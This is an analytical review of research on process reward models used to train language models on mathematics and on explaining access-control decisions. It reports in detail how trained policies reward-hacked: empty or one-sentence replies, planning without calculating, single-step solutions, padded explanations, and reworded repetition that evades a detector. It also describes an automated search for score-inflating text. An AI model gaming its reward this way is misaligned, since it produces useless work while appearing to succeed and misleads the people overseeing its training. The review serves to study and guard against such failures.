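The paper gives conflicting results for swapping in an unrelated question. These averages, from its appendix, show Qwen's score falling further than Skywork's. The main text reports the opposite, with the distribution of Skywork's score changes peaking around −0.8 and Qwen's changes staying near zero. In the appendix, Skywork's changes have a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.25, and a distribution with those values can't have its only peak at −0.8. At least one account must be wrong, so the paper doesn't establish which PRM is better at detecting a swapped question.

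The Qwen PRM's score fell sharply when the numbers in the question no longer matched the solution. When a solution made unfounded assumptions, the score usually either dropped by about 1 or hardly changed, so the average change of −0.78 suggests that the PRM missed roughly a fifth of them. But removing the question lowered the score by only 0.07, so the score can't depend much on whether the solution answers the question.

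The team also ran an automated search for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. The search worked very well against the smaller Skywork model, slightly against the larger one and not at all against Qwen.

### Training on the scores alone

For the main experiment, the team used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model, on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. One run used scores from the smaller Skywork PRM as the reward, and the other used scores from the Qwen PRM. The team tracked accuracy during training but did not include it in the reward.

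In the Skywork run, the average score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3 to 4 per cent. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, as Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, so the peak amounts to about one right answer. Skywork's score is an estimated probability of success, so the PRM came to assign about an 80 per cent chance of success to solutions that succeeded at most 4 per cent of the time. Tiwari and colleagues describe these solutions as elaborate but flawed.

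The Qwen run failed faster. The score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

Responding with only the empty sentence is a good strategy under the minimum rule, because it makes no mathematical claim that could be marked down. Suppose an honest attempt has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of a high score. All ten get high scores only 11 per cent of the time, and otherwise a low-scoring step sets the reward. Once every response in a group is the empty sentence, GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the reward does not push the policy back towards attempting problems.

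The minimum rule is only part of the explanation. When a response has only one step, the last score, the lowest score and the product are all the same number, so the sentence would have scored 1.0 under any of these rules. The choice of rule affects only how far honest attempts score below it.

The deeper problem is what the PRM measures. A score of 1.0 is reasonable if it measures whether the step is correct, since even a perfect checker would find no error in the sentence. A score for the chance of success would be close to zero, because this policy almost always fails on AIME problems. A score for progress would also be about zero, because the sentence brings the solution no closer.

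The two runs therefore failed for different reasons. The Skywork PRM scored the solutions very inaccurately, while the Qwen PRM accurately scored a response that nobody wanted. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency instead of verifying reasoning. That describes the Skywork run fairly well but doesn't fit the Qwen PRM, which heavily penalised mismatched numbers and gave full marks to a sentence with no reasoning to verify.

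The Qwen run also shows that the earlier search revealed little about training. That search only added text to flawed solutions. Under the minimum rule, extra text does little for a solution that already contains a low-scoring step, but a policy in training can leave that step out.

### The rephrasing test

The Skywork policy's higher scores could have come from better reasoning that still fell short of the right answer, or from wording that the PRM happened to score highly. To separate the two, the team had the trained policy write solutions to AIME 2025 problems, which it had not trained on, and then rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. Rephrasing should remove only the part of the score that came from the wording.

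The untrained policy's solutions scored 0.246 on average. The trained policy's scored 0.641, which fell to 0.472 after rephrasing. The share of the gain that disappeared is

$$\frac{0.641-0.472}{0.641-0.246}=\frac{0.169}{0.395}\approx 0.43$$

The team attributes this 43 per cent to style and the other 57 per cent to content. Content here includes everything that rephrasing preserves, such as a solution's structure, its amount of algebra and its final answer, and the PRM may overrate any of these. Accuracy barely moved on the training problems, so better mathematics probably explains little of the 57 per cent. The 43 per cent therefore measures only the reward hacking that depended on wording, and the total was probably much larger.

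The figure for style could also be slightly too high, because rephrasing lowers scores a little even when a solution hasn't been optimised. The larger Skywork PRM's scores fell by 0.02 in the editing tests. Subtracting that from the drop of 0.169 would reduce the share to 38 per cent. Rephrasing the untrained policy's solutions as well would have been a better control, but the paper gives no scores for that.

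Rewording lowered the trained policy's score by 0.169, though it had hardly affected the scores of ordinary solutions. The difference may be partly due to model size, since the team edited solutions for the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM and trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter one. A more general reason is that training keeps whatever wording raises the score, whereas GPT-4o's edits were not chosen to raise it. A PRM can be insensitive to nearly all changes of wording and still overrate a few phrases, which a policy will then learn. Passing an editing test is therefore weak evidence that a PRM is safe to train against.

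### How fair was the test?

Accuracy might have stayed flat even with a perfect PRM, because the policy could barely solve an AIME problem at the start. Most groups of responses would probably have contained no right answer, so checking answers would also have given the policy very little to learn from.

The problem set was also tiny, which makes it easier for a policy to learn tricks specific to those problems. This can't fully explain Skywork's inflated scores, because they carried over to AIME 2025. The paper doesn't report the KL coefficient or the number of random seeds, so it's hard to know how typical the runs are or whether a stronger penalty would have delayed the collapse.

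The team also did not mix in an outcome reward, as many developers would. Doing so may not have helped much here, because an answer check gives 0 to both the empty sentence and nearly every real attempt by a policy this weak. The PRM's scores would still have determined which of the two was reinforced. On problems that the policy can sometimes solve, an answer check would favour real attempts over the empty sentence.

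The strongest evidence is therefore the rise in the scores rather than the lack of progress in accuracy, because an accurate estimate of success should have stayed low while the policy kept failing, however hard the problems were. Ordinary training exposed the PRMs' weaknesses in both runs, without anyone designing an attack.

### Stronger policies and easier problems

In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether a PRM can make a competent policy collapse. They trained three policies on about 8,500 problems from the harder levels of the MATH dataset, with three random seeds for each combination of policy and reward. Their supervised PRM learned from the human labels in PRM800K, and their training method credited each response with approximately its lowest step score.

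A general-purpose policy with 7 billion parameters collapsed after about 30 training steps. It began to produce empty or nearly empty replies, some just blank lines, which the PRM scored at about 0.65. A mathematics policy of the same size collapsed within 50 steps. This failure can occur without a weak policy or a set of 30 problems.

However, a mathematics policy with 1.5 billion parameters improved before collapsing after several hundred steps. Its last saved versions before collapse averaged 74.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 70.0 per cent for policies trained on an answer check. Training on a PRM's scores can evidently improve a policy before making it worse, as Gao and colleagues found with outcome reward models. Adding an answer check on 10 per cent of the problems did not prevent collapse in any of the three policies, and one run with the smallest policy collapsed earlier.

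Their own PRM was trained on the same solutions, but instead of human labels it used the probabilities that a language model gave to "correct" and "incorrect" after each step. With this reward, both mathematics policies completed training with no sign of reward hacking. The larger one reached 82.9 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 80.1 per cent when the reward was an answer check.

The general-purpose policy still hacked this PRM, though it took about 100 steps and the result was milder. The policy wrote one correct step of the solution and stopped. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, it stated only that the two cases were 2n − 7 = 3 and 2n − 7 = −3, and the PRM scored this 0.99. As in the Berkeley run with the Qwen PRM, the policy avoided errors by not attempting the rest of the problem.

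To find the source of the difference, Gadetsky and colleagues then trained another PRM in the ordinary supervised way, but on labels from their unsupervised PRM. The empty replies disappeared, so the labels seem to matter more than the training method. The policy instead put its entire solution into one long step, which Rahman and colleagues had also seen.

### Training a PRM against an opponent

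If policies exploit a PRM's mistakes, one remedy is to find those mistakes first and train the PRM on them. Tiwari and colleagues recommend this, and Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) had already tried a version of it in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models against each other. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution to include an error, and the PRM judges whether the new step is correct.

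The PRM earns 1 point for a right judgement and loses 1 for a wrong one. The generator earns 1 point for an error the PRM accepts, gets 0 for one the PRM catches, and loses 1 if its step is still correct. A program decides whether the step is wrong by comparing it with the original, so nobody has to label the errors. The two models train in turns. Half of the PRM's training examples are correct steps, and the other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still catch old errors as it learns new ones.

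The errors became subtler over time. In one problem, a die changes in one of two ways after the first roll, and the task is to find the chance that the second roll is a 2. At first, the generator miscounted the odd faces. Later, it worked out the chance correctly for each case, 2/6 and 1/6, but weighted the two equally and got 1/4. The second case is twice as likely as the first, so the right answer is 2/9.

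Juneja and colleagues used the PRM to guide four language models on five mathematics benchmarks, and reported an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best other PRM. But their averages don't match the individual scores they print, and a simple mean of those scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points. The PRM still missed some errors, particularly when a solution used a theorem without checking its conditions. In one case, it accepted a solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms don't alternate. This gap is important because Mang and colleagues found that skipped conditions were the most common flaw in solutions from an outcome-trained policy.

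They also tested the PRM in reinforcement learning, by training a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model with GRPO on the MATH dataset:

| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench (engineering entrance exam) |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 76.8% | 43.2% |
| Final answer only | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Best other PRM | 83.0% | 51.6% |
| Adversarially trained PRM | 86.8% | 58.6% |

These are substantial gains, and the policy clearly didn't collapse into empty text. But the runs with PRMs also included a reward for the right final answer and a KL penalty, and the starting model could already solve most of the MATH-500 problems. The other PRM, which had no adversarial training of this kind, also improved the policy. The conditions were therefore too mild to show whether adversarial training prevents the kind of failure seen at Berkeley. The paper also doesn't plot reward against accuracy during training, which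 would have shown whether the two had begun to diverge.

In *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, Shihab and Afrin (2026) applied a similar idea to the Qwen PRM. They searched for edits that made a right answer wrong while raising its score, then trained the PRM to score such edits lower. A new search succeeded at most half as often, and the worst case it found was less severe. They did not train a policy against the retrained PRM.

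Neither method targets the sentence that the Qwen PRM failed on. Shihab and Afrin started from correct solutions and looked for changes that made the answer wrong. In Juneja and colleagues' game, the generator loses a point whenever its step contains no error, so training discourages harmless but empty steps and the PRM isn't trained to mark them down.

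## Changing how step scores are added up: the PURE experiments

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models (PRMs) while developing its reasoning model R1, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. Single steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Their correctness is also hard to judge, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. A learned PRM also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the training. DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking finished responses and guiding searches, but in large-scale reinforcement learning their benefit was small relative to the computation they added. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 to reason using rewards from answer checks and test suites, plus an equally weighted reward for correct formatting. Its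 accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

DeepSeek gives no measurements of the failure and cautions that such failures don't prove the approach can't work. Its point about reward hacking applies to any learned reward model. DeepSeek also left outcome reward models out of its reasoning training, and it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final stage because longer use could lead to reward hacking. As evidence that hacking is inevitable, it cites the 2022 study by Gao and colleagues, who tested only outcome reward models.

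In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) more specifically blame how training combines the step scores. Developers who use a PRM to choose between finished solutions often judge each solution by its lowest-scoring step, whereas reinforcement learning normally adds the scores up. The team replaced the sum with a minimum and called the method PURE, short for process supervised reinforcement learning.

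### The sum and the minimum

Suppose a response has n steps with scores r₁ to rₙ. The return of step t, written G_t, is the credit that the step receives before the algorithm subtracts a baseline. The usual rule is

$$G_t^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

where γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later scores if it is below 1. A step gets credit for its own score and for everything after it, because it helped to bring about what followed. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* uses the same kind of sum.

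Let w be the step with the lowest score. The PURE rule is

$$G_t^{\min} = \begin{cases}\min(r_t,\dots,r_n) & \text{if } t\le w\\ 0 & \text{if } t>w\end{cases}$$

The method penalises every step up to the lowest-scoring one for leading to it. Later steps can't change the minimum score, so the method neither rewards nor penalises them.

The table applies both rules, with γ = 1, to an invented response. The first three steps describe a plan, the fourth contains a mistake in carrying it out, and the fifth continues from there.

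| Step | Score | Summed return | Return under the minimum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.3 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The solution fails, but summing the step scores gives the planning steps large positive returns and the attempt to carry out the plan a negative one. Training therefore makes the policy more likely to plan and less likely to calculate. The policy could raise its total from 2.3 to 2.6 by stopping after the plan, or raise it further by continuing to plan. Ten planning steps at 0.9 each add up to 9, while a perfect five-step solution can earn at most 5 if the top score per step is 1.

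Cheng and colleagues show the same pattern in a real response with three planning steps and six solving steps. When step scores were summed, the planning steps had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82. The PRM scored the first solving step 0.90, but its return was −0.17 because the steps after it scored badly. Under an approximate version of the minimum rule, all nine returns were negative, and the first wrong step had the lowest. An answer check would also have discouraged every step of this response.

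The minimum rule weakens the incentive to avoid solving the problem but doesn't remove it. The three planning steps in the table would score 0.8 on their own, still much better than the −0.5 for a failed attempt. But more planning steps no longer raise the score, and a complete, correct solution can score as high as a plan.

Whether summing is a mistake also depends on what the scores mean. If each score measures progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, then the sum is the final chance minus the initial one, and a planning step that brings the solution no closer adds nothing to the sum. Summing correctness scores causes trouble because every correct step earns a reward, whether or not the solution needed it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) had already reported that policies could inflate their returns from a PRM by repeating unnecessary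 steps. It proposed capping high scores, or taking the difference between adjacent steps' scores so that most terms cancel in the sum.

Summing step scores does not always lead to collapse. Math-Shepherd gave a PRM score after every step and trained with PPO, which ordinarily sums rewards. The resulting policy did slightly better than one trained against an outcome reward model.

### Getting a minimum out of a sum

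Standard training code adds rewards up, so the team changed the scores instead of the code. Before training uses them, each score becomes

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}\; r_i$$

The fraction is a weight that is larger for lower scores, and the weights of all the steps add up to 1. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight and every other score becomes zero. The new scores from step t onwards then add up to the lowest score if the worst step is among them, and to zero otherwise, which is the minimum rule.

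At T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the worst step in the table gets 99.9 per cent of the weight, and the returns almost match those in the last column. At T = 1, the worst step gets only 44 per cent, and the first two steps again have positive returns, of 0.12 and 0.02. A high temperature therefore brings back some of the reward for planning.

The team compared three temperatures on a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters. The average over five benchmarks was 45.6 at T = 0.1, and 42.8 at both 0.01 and 1. This is weak evidence for 0.1, because two of the benchmarks are very small. There also seems to be a labelling error. The paper describes the T = 0.1 run as using both the PRM and reference answers, but its five scores are identical to the main results for the PRM alone.

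### What happened in training

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. It scored 57.5 on ProcessBench, the error-finding benchmark, slightly above the 56.5 scored by the PRM that Alibaba's Qwen team trained on the same labels. It was therefore reasonably good at evaluating ordinary solutions.

The policies were a general-purpose Qwen2.5 model and two Qwen2.5 mathematics models, with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on about 8,000 of the harder problems in the MATH dataset. The reward came from the PRM alone, from an answer check alone, or from both. In the combined runs, only a tenth of the problems had reference answers, so the PRM supplied most of the signal.

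When step scores were summed, training of the larger mathematics model collapsed at step 25. Including the reference answers did not prevent this. The average benchmark score fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by step 80, and it was still falling then, according to *Logs of PURE*, the team's published training record.

The minimum rule did much better. With the PRM alone, the same model improved until about step 270, when its share of correct answers dropped sharply while the PRM's scores rose. Every PRM-only run eventually led to reward hacking. When the team added the reference answers, training stayed stable. The PRM-only runs used half the learning rate of the others, so the reference answers probably helped more than this comparison suggests.

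Runs that used the PRM reached a given accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30 per cent of the steps needed by runs that used the answer check. The saving in computation is smaller, because a second 7-billion-parameter model has to process all the responses at every step. The PRM also depends on 800,000 human labels, whereas the answer check needs only an answer for each problem.

When Gadetsky and colleagues repeated the combined runs with the PURE code and its recommended settings but their own supervised PRM, a tenth of the answers did not prevent the collapse into empty replies. They had built that PRM on a 14-billion-parameter general-purpose model instead of a mathematics model. They suggest that a larger share of answers, or different weights on the two rewards, might have changed the result. A tenth of the answers was enough for PURE's PRM, but developers can't assume it will be enough for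 others.

### How the policies exploited the PRM

Cheng and colleagues describe three kinds of reward hacking, each with a different cause.

Policies trained with the summing rule planned solutions without carrying them out. For example, when asked to evaluate 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, which equals 12, a policy wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use and how to combine the terms, but never put in any numbers. The PRM scored planning steps higher than solving steps, and summing widened the gap. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports a similar problem in an agent trained to edit video. Late in training, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence but often stopped before committing to a result, so its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. Phasing out the process reward partway through training reduced the problem.

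Some policies put the whole solution into a single step because of the baseline, the amount that the algorithm subtracts from a return to get the advantage. The version that failed subtracted the average score per step in the other responses to the same problem at every step. Suppose that average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total of 0.8. The advantage at the start of a one-step response is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7. For a ten-step response it is 0.8 − 10 × 0.1 = −0.2. The policy is penalised for each extra step even though the two totals are equal.

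The PRM treated blank lines as the breaks between steps, so the policy stopped writing blank lines. In one case, the policy had to find a median of a triangle with sides of 34, 34 and 32. It placed the corners at coordinates that made one of the equal sides 32 long, and got √545, or about 23.3, instead of 30. The PRM could give only one score to the whole solution, so it could not check each step separately.

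To solve this, the team calculated the baseline over tokens and scaled it by the maximum response length, so that it no longer depends on the number of steps. Rahman and colleagues describe a broader difficulty with methods such as GRPO, that steps in different responses to a problem aren't directly comparable. The third step of one solution may be a plan and the third step of another a final calculation, so an average over steps is a poor standard for either. The minimum rule may also encourage one-step solutions, since a response with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Gadetsky and colleagues saw such solutions when they ran the PURE code with one of their PRMs.

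The most common failure with the PRM alone was a reply that ignored the problem, such as "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or an empty response. The policy that Tiwari and colleagues trained on a PRM's lowest step score failed in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues say this happens because a PRM of this kind scores each step using only the text up to that point, so it can't take into account that nothing follows. They regard the failure as inevitable with current PRMs.

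The explanation is plausible, but "inevitable" is too strong. Gadetsky and colleagues' unsupervised PRM processes text the same way, but neither it nor the PRM they trained on its labels led to empty replies. The way a PRM processes text may make empty replies possible, but its training labels seem to affect whether those replies score well.

### The headline averages

The paper's best-known result compares the three rewards on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. On average, the model solved 49.3% of problems with the PRM alone, 48.3% with the answer check alone and 53.3% with both. The table shows the scores behind these averages. The last column leaves out AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems from an American school competition.

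| Reward | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Stated average | Average without AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 37.5 |
| PRM alone | 81.8 | 38.2 | 44.7 | 16.7 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 45.4 |
| Answer check alone | 79.4 | 36.8 | 41.8 | 23.3 | 60.0 | 48.3 | 45.3 |
| Both | 82.6 | 37.1 | 44.1 | 20.0 | 82.5 | 53.3 | 46.0 |

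Nearly all of the advantage of combining the rewards comes from AMC 2023, where the combined policy solved 33 problems and each of the others solved 24. Those nine extra problems account for 4.5 points of its 5-point lead over the policy trained on answers alone. Without AMC 2023, the three averages are nearly equal, at 45.4, 45.3 and 46.0. A score on 40 problems has a standard error of six to eight points, so a single result on this benchmark is weak evidence.

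The PRM's one-point lead over the answer check also looks like a mistake. Its printed average is 49.3, but its five printed scores average 48.3, which would equal the answer check's average. Either the printed average or one of the scores is wrong. An AMC score of 65.0 instead of 60.0 would account for the difference.

The team also reports the best checkpoint from each run, out of those saved every 50 steps. Choosing the best of about ten checkpoints favours lucky results, particularly on small benchmarks, and the paper mentions no separate set of problems for making the choice. Reporting the best checkpoint also hides the collapse of the PRM-only runs, since that checkpoint comes from before the reward hacking. A developer without reference answers would have only the PRM's scores, which kept rising as accuracy fell. The benchmark results for the PRM-only runs therefore show the policy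 at its peak, which can't be identified without the reference answers that this method is supposed to make unnecessary.

The evidence for combining the rewards is stronger on the other two models, where the gain over the answer check alone is about three points even without AMC 2023, a small benchmark. Without that benchmark, the general-purpose policy averaged 44.5 with both rewards, 41.0 with the answer check and 42.0 with the PRM. The smaller mathematics model averaged 40.4, 37.0 and 37.9.

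Gadetsky and colleagues confirmed only part of this. They tested on MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench, using the last versions saved before any collapse. The smaller mathematics model averaged 46.5 after training with the supervised PRM and a tenth of the answers, against 43.2 with the answer check. The general-purpose model showed no gain, averaging 47.2 against 47.7. The larger mathematics model collapsed too quickly to evaluate. Combining a PRM with some answers may well help a small policy, but there is little evidence that it helps larger ones.

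### Collapse within five updates

Cheng and colleagues also studied a collapse that they attribute to the answer check. They trained the general-purpose model with the minimum rule and with reference answers for a tenth of the problems, but doubled the PRM's rewards. Training went well for about 360 steps. By then some wrong responses had become long and repetitive, but this did no visible harm.

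At step 361, responses with accepted answers also began to repeat themselves heavily and hit the length limit of 8,192 tokens. They still received full reward because the answer check covered only the answer. Rewards and accuracy collapsed at step 365. Each step made one policy update, so the whole change took at most five updates. This fits how outcome rewards work, since the answer check gives the same credit to every token in an accepted response, including thousands of tokens of repetition.

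The team tried to fix this by detecting repetitive responses and giving them a reward of 0 instead of 1. They measured repetition by looking for stretches of identical text within a response. The policy then learned to repeat itself in different words, which the measure didn't detect, and training still collapsed.

The timing supports the team's explanation but doesn't prove it. Doubling the PRM's rewards made this run unusual, and the paper doesn't show the same collapse in a run with only an answer check. The PRM may have contributed, because a correct statement is still correct when the policy repeats it, so scoring for correctness alone doesn't penalise the repetition. Cheng and colleagues say that a PRM could learn to recognise such text, but their PRM's training data contained none.

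## Process rewards measured against an exact standard: explanations of access decisions

Teams that trained policies against learned process reward models (PRMs) could check the final answers exactly, but not the reasoning that the PRM scored. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) chose a task where a program can compute the true quality of the stated reasons. They trained policies on deliberately flawed rewards and also scored every response with this program.

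### Computing the reasons for a decision

The task comes from access control. An AI agent asks to do something, such as send an email, and a gate allows or blocks the request. The gate is a short program with an ordered list of rules based on ten features of the request, including the tool, the destination, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. A language model sees the request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program then picks out the features the explanation cites.

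A good explanation cites the features that settled the decision. A set of features is sufficient if the decision would stay the same whatever values the other features took. It is a minimal sufficient reason if removing any one of its features would make it insufficient.

Suppose a gate uses only three features of a message: whether it contains credentials, its destination and the sender's role. Its one rule blocks any message that contains credentials and is going to a public website, so it blocks an intern who tries to send one. Credentials and destination together are a minimal sufficient reason for that decision. They are sufficient because the gate would block the message whoever sent it. Credentials alone are not sufficient, since the gate lets them go to an internal address. All three features together are sufficient but not minimal, because the role is unnecessary.

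A decision can have several minimal sufficient reasons. For example, the gate allows a message that has no credentials and is going to an internal address, and either fact alone would have been enough to allow it.

The gates' ten features have 124,416 possible combinations of values, called contexts. The program stores the decision for each one. To test a set of features, it checks whether all contexts with the same values for those features have the same decision. There are only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets to test, so it can list every minimal sufficient reason exactly.

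The true reward is

$$r^* = \frac{2PR}{P+R} - \text{penalties}$$

where precision P is the share of cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason. Recall R is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation cites, for whichever reason it covers best. The fraction is the F1 score of the two. The penalties are for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

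The table applies this to the blocked message, leaving out penalties. The last two columns, the sufficiency score and the outcome check, are flawed substitutes. The sufficiency score is the fraction of contexts with the same cited values that get the same decision. The outcome check tests only whether the explanation states the right decision.

| Features cited | Precision | Recall | True reward | Sufficiency score | Outcome check |
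|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials, destination | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0.67 | 1 | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Credentials | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Role | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

This is a process reward because it depends on the reasons as well as the decision, but it gives the whole explanation one score rather than scoring each step. It measures whether the reasons are right about the gate, not whether the model used them to reach its decision.

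### Scoring the checkers before training

Arunkumar and colleagues built seven kinds of flawed checker, modelled on shortcuts that developers take. Besides the outcome check and the sufficiency score, they used:

- a recall-only score, which leaves out precision;
- a noisy checker, which flips each feature between cited and not cited with a fixed probability;
- a coarse checker, which can't tell related features apart, such as three flags for what a message contains;
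- an outdated checker, whose copy of the gate lacks one rule;
- a language-model judge, in which Claude Haiku picks out the cited features and a program does the rest.

Before any training, the team ran each checker on test texts whose cited features they controlled. Some texts cited exactly the right features, others cited everything, and others cited only irrelevant ones. The team then took pairs of texts with different true rewards and measured the selection error:

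$$s = \Pr(\text{the worse text scores higher}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(\text{tie})$$

A checker that ranks every pair correctly has a selection error of 0, and one that guesses at random has 0.5. The outcome check gives full marks to all four explanations in the table, so every pair of them ties and counts as half an error. Some test texts also stated the wrong decision, but the check's overall selection error was 0.504, so its successes and mistakes on those texts must have roughly cancelled out.

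The sufficiency score had a selection error of 0.208. It favours explanations padded with irrelevant features. If two of ten features matter, an explanation that cites all ten has a precision of 0.2 and a true reward of 0.33, while one that cites only one of the two relevant features has a true reward of 0.67. The sufficiency score still ranks the padded explanation higher.

A checker can also rank correctly but score too high or too low. If it added 0.3 to every score, its selection error would be 0, and the addition would disappear when GRPO subtracts the group average. The team therefore recorded the average difference from the true reward separately. A checker is over-generous ("optimistic" in the paper) if its scores are too high on average, and over-strict if they are too low.

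### What 150 steps of training did

The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Supervised training on example explanations had brought it to an average true reward of 0.731 on 96 requests from gates kept out of training. Each run then trained it for 150 steps with a simple form of GRPO, using eight explanations per request. Where the table gives two figures, they come from two runs with different random seeds. The selection errors here are for the gates used in training, so they differ slightly from the earlier figures.

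| Reward in training | Average error | Selection error | Steps with no signal | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact process reward | None | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Over-generous | 0.209 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Over-generous | 0.193 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Over-generous | 0.453 | 137 | 0.714 |
| Coarse features | Over-generous | 0.036 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
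| 5% noise | Over-strict | 0.080 | 0 | 0.821 |
| 15% noise | Over-strict | 0.192 | 0, 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | Over-strict | 0.351 | 0 | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Over-strict | 0.066 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | Over-strict | 0.090 | 26 | 0.865 |

Training on the exact reward raised the average to 0.871. Over-optimisation was impossible in these runs because the training score was the true reward, so they mainly show that the policy could learn the task. The two runs differ by 0.067, so small differences elsewhere in the table may not be meaningful.

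Training on the sufficiency score made the explanations worse than they were at the start. On the held-out gates, the first run ended with a sufficiency score of 0.940 and a true reward of 0.667. Over 150 steps, the average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in the first run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. In the first run with the exact reward, the average fell from 5.3 to 3.9.

According to one late explanation, the gate blocked an email because an intern with no authentication, read-only scope and two earlier violations had tried to send personal data and credentials to a public website. The explanation cited eight features, but only three settled the decision. Its sufficiency score was 1.00 and its true reward was 0.55. A reader couldn't tell from it what to change to get the email through, even though it sounds thorough. Explanations in this run became slightly shorter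 on average, so monitoring their length would not have caught the padding.

The recall-only score failed in the same way, ending at 0.974 on the held-out gates when the true reward was 0.692. Neither score penalises irrelevant features, so citing more features never lowers either score.

The outcome check failed differently, because the prompt contains the decision and nearly every explanation stated it correctly. The rewards in a group were therefore usually identical, and 137 of the 150 steps gave the policy nothing to learn from. The final true reward was 0.714, within measurement error of the starting value. The policy didn't exploit the check, but it also didn't improve as it did with the exact reward.

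*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that a run in this state can look healthy because the reward is high and the dashboard is busy. Groups with identical rewards are also more common than average success rates suggest. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model that solved about a quarter of grade-school problems. If every problem had been equally hard, 32 per cent of groups of four answers would have had identical rewards. The measured figure was 69 per cent, because the model solved some problems nearly every time and others almost never.

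Doubling the group size raised final accuracy from 28.4 to 81.7 per cent. Nie and colleagues also replaced the group average with a fixed reference, so that a right answer always has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. With groups of four, accuracy reached 73.8 per cent. Neither change would much improve the access-control explanations. A larger group would still consist almost entirely of correct decisions, and a fixed reference would reinforce every explanation equally, whether its reasons were right or wrong.

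Noise caused losses about as large as padding did. If the checker misreads each feature 15 per cent of the time, it misreads at least one of ten features with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80 per cent. It therefore scored most explanations for a set of features they hadn't cited, and many updates pushed the policy in the wrong direction. True reward ended below its starting value in both runs, although the paper describes the effect as dilution. The training settings also mattered. With a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, true reward under the same noise fell to 0.083 on a small test, and even one run with the exact reward fell to 0.401.

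The outdated checker did no visible harm. Deleting one gate's most important rule changed 10 per cent of its decisions, and policies trained with outdated rules ended with proxy scores far below their true rewards. But the checker still ranked most explanations correctly, and GRPO mostly uses the ranking within a group.

The language-model judge also did no measurable harm, although the team had informally expected the policy to exploit it. This result is only mildly reassuring about such judges, because it comes from one run in which the judge only listed the cited features and a program computed the reward from them. A judge that gives an overall verdict could go wrong in more ways.

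### A formula for the damage

Arunkumar and colleagues define damage as the average final true reward with the exact checker, 0.871, minus that of the run in question. They fit it with

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where s is the selection error, u the share of steps that gave a learning signal, and β a slope. The idea is that s measures how badly the checker ranks responses and u how often those rankings reach the policy. The slope is 1.81 for over-generous checkers and 0.77 for over-strict ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, and the actual damage was 0.204. For the outcome check it gives 0.07, less than half of the actual 0.158.

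The team chose the formula after these runs, so the fit describes the runs and doesn't test a prediction. Their main conclusion is that over-generous checkers do 2.3 times as much damage as over-strict ones with the same ranking error. They suggest that an over-generous checker rewards a particular bad habit, which the policy can learn, whereas an over-strict one mostly wastes the training signal.

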